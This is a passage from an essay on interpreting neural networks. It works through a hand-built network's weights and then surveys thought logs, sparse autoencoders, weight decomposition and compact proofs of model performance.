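| input 1 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| input 2 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
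| input 3 | −6 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 2 | −2 |
| input 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| input 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| input 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| input 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The next table shows what a reader could work out from each description.

| Question | Rule alone | Rule, exception and error rates | Full weights |
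|---|---|---|---|
| What is the usual answer for 2-5-7? | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8 |
| What is the usual answer for 1-4-7? | 1-4-8 (wrong) | 1-4-7 | 1-4-7 |
| How often is output 7 wrong for 1-5-7? | can't tell | 27% | 27% |
| How often does output 7 come on if inputs 1, 5, 7 and 8 are all on? | can't tell | can't tell | 88% |
| What is the usual answer for 1-4-7 without the weights of ±2? | can't tell | can't tell | 1-4-8 |
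| How often does output 7 come on for 1-4-7 after one correction for 1-5-7? | can't tell | can't tell | 27%, down from 73% |

To answer the last question, a reader also needs the learning rule. If output 7 wrongly comes on for 1-5-7, the program lowers the weights from inputs 1, 5 and 7 by 1 each. The net input for 1-4-7 then falls from 1 to −1 (1 + 2 − 4), so after a single correction to a regular pattern, the network usually treats the exception as regular.

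The rule can be stated in one line and the error rates in a few more. The full description needs 73 numbers: 64 weights, eight thresholds and a temperature. The 1986 past-tense network has so many weights that only a computer could work out its responses from them.

More detail doesn't always require more length, however. Here is another description of the small network:

*Repeat the first two units. Give 7 a score by adding 2 if unit 1 is on, 2 if unit 4 is on and 3 if unit 8 is on, and subtracting 3 if unit 7 is on. Turn on output 7 with the logistic probability for this score, and output 8 with the probability for minus the score.*

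This description is about as long as the list of error rates, but all the error rates follow from it, and so do the answers to the questions about damage and unusual inputs. It covers more because it describes the mechanism that produces the errors. We could write it only because we had chosen the weights ourselves. For a trained network, researchers have to find a description like this, or another kind that serves as well.

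### Reading beliefs off a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes describing networks by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He challenges researchers to build a "thought log", a system that would take the computational facts about a network and list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move wins, and the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

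In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers adapts this problem to neural networks. Researchers have nearly all the relevant facts about a network, but they don't have a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Many theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what the state brings about), and theories that combine the two are increasingly common.

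Nobody has built a full thought log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. In the closest existing method he discusses, Feng and colleagues (2024) decoded statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a network's activations. They trained probes to detect names and countries, and another to detect which name belonged with which country. The method works only for kinds of statement the researchers chose in advance.

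Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. These networks re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, and could interpret just under half of them. But the method is better at finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than at finding whole propositions.

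Chalmers points out that a log might never end. A network that believes the past tense of "walk" is "walked" arguably also believes that either this is so or Paris is in Spain, and any other statement could replace the one about Paris. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are currently active, or only the most important ones, or letting people search for the ones they want. A log of active attitudes would probably omit the past-tense rule, which a network stores in its weights if it stores it at all. A search would find the belief about "walk" both in a network that has memorised "walked" and in one that works it out from the stem, so it would miss the difference that Evans and Davies wanted to capture. Recording the mechanisms as well would capture that difference, but the explanation would then come from the mechanisms rather than the logged attitudes.

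Another objection is that networks have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can define "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This avoids the dispute about minds but makes the attribution less informative. The 1986 network might well have a generalized belief that verbs take *-ed*, but saying so would repeat the coarse description we wanted to improve.

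Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict a system better than explanations in terms of attitudes. He defends the latter because people can understand them, and because they give reasons for actions and capture generalisations. This defence is strong for a system that pursues goals but weaker for a network that only inflects verbs. It matters a great deal whether a system with goals represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

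Degrees of confidence are not error rates, so recording them does not capture how reliable a network is. In the hand-built network, output 7 comes on 73 percent of the time for 1-4-7. We could log this as 73 percent confidence that 7 is the answer, or as complete confidence combined with an unreliable output unit. Without its record of mechanisms, a thought log would also omit how exceptions affect regular cases and which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Even with that record, it would not show how further training would change the network.

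### Splitting the weights into components

Weights are a natural basis for a general description because, as Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains, they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But they are hard to interpret one at a time. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split all of a network's weights into components, each of which can extend over many units and layers. If θ is the list of all the weights, then

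θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

where each P is a list of the same length as θ. Their method searches for components that add up to the original weights, that are as simple as possible, and of which the network needs as few as possible for any one input. The aim is the shortest description of the network's mechanisms.

In the hand-built network for the rule of 78, the weights that implement the swap would form one component, and the weights that implement the exception would form another. Because 1-5-7 uses the exception component and 2-5-7 does not, a decomposition can identify which regular cases an exception affects.

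A decomposition might also help with sets of weights that look different but behave identically. In the network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained, much of the contribution from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 cancels out in every pattern. A decomposition could collect the cancelling weights into a component that isn't needed for any pattern.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compressed 40 inputs into 10 hidden units and then reconstructed them. The components matched the directions of the true mechanisms almost exactly but were about 6 percent too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, and the method found a component for each function. It did the same when the 50 units were split between two layers, although more of the components mixed two functions.

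This method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version for slightly larger networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters (its weights and other trained numbers). They divided the weights into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. The model's output should then stay the same if they remove any combination of the other pieces. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because the effects of two removed pieces that the model does use might cancel out.

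About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed 205 of them for an average token. But when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that seemed necessary, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. They also had a program search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 steps, the model still produced text that was not entirely nonsensical, but after 160, its predictions were almost unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but the result still leaves doubt about whether those pieces are unnecessary.

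The pieces were still useful. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. That would be a large step, since BLOOM, one of the models Merullo and colleagues studied, has more than 2,600 times as many parameters as the model they edited.

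In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs and assigning everything else to one catch-all component. This would suit the past tense, because researchers could choose prompts that require past-tense forms. But the result might not show whether the same weights also help to form plurals, because the catch-all component would handle plurals.

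Of the proposals so far, weight decomposition comes closest to identifying which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what else those parts do. It doesn't establish how widely a rule applies, because the method uses a sample of inputs to learn which parts matter. A part that the model needs for every regular verb in the sample might still depend on sounds that all those verbs happen to contain. A decomposition of the present weights also doesn't show how further training would change them.

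### Proofs whose length measures understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed the question of range by proving that a network is right on at least a certain share of all its possible inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this, but such a proof is very long. To shorten it without weakening the guarantee, they had to use knowledge of how the network works. They therefore treated a short proof with a good guarantee as a sign of understanding.

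We can do the same for the rule of 78. Suppose that output 7 comes on whenever its net input is positive. Checking all 18 patterns one by one proves that the network is always right. But if we know that units 1 and 4 each contribute 2 and the other early units contribute nothing, three checks are enough:

- If 8 is on, the net input is at least 3, so output 7 correctly comes on (nine patterns).
- If 7 is on with at most one of 1 and 4, the net input is at most 2 − 3 = −1, so output 7 correctly stays off (eight patterns).
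- For 1-4-7, the net input is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so output 7 correctly comes on.

Now suppose we know only that the first two units contribute between 0 and 4 in total. The patterns with 8 are still safe. For the patterns with 7, the net input could be from −3 to 1, so we have to count all nine as possible errors. This proof takes two checks but guarantees only 50 percent accuracy, although the network is always right.

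Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer of attention, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that the transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
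|---|---|---|
| run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| use the whole explanation, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with 34 million operations uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a transformer is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it must also be right when the input contains several different other numbers.

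A proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which makes it a strict test of the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for the transformers that their explanation fitted more closely. This requirement also causes the method's main difficulty. When they simplified three tables of weights separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the proof had to cover the worst possible combination of these errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a long proof may reflect unstructured noise in the network as well as gaps in our understanding.

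*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it, so such proofs could be used to check a weight decomposition. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

For the past tense, a proof could rule out rivals such as "add *-ed* to stems of up to thirty sounds", at least up to some stated length, which no test on sample verbs can do. With 35 sounds, there are about 1.8 billion possible strings of six, so testing every string would be laborious even for short stems and impossible for stems of 31 sounds. But a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer. This is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but not for the past tense of "gling", because speakers disagree about it.

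We can't tell from a guaranteed average which verbs a network gets wrong, though researchers could prove separate guarantees for different kinds of verb. The proof also applies to only one task and one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't cover other uses of the same parts or the effects of further training.

Researchers can always test how further training would change the network by training a copy on new examples and comparing it with the original. For instance, they could add irregular verbs to the training data and count how many regular verbs the copy then gets wrong. This would show the effect of those verbs, but a different set might have a different effect.
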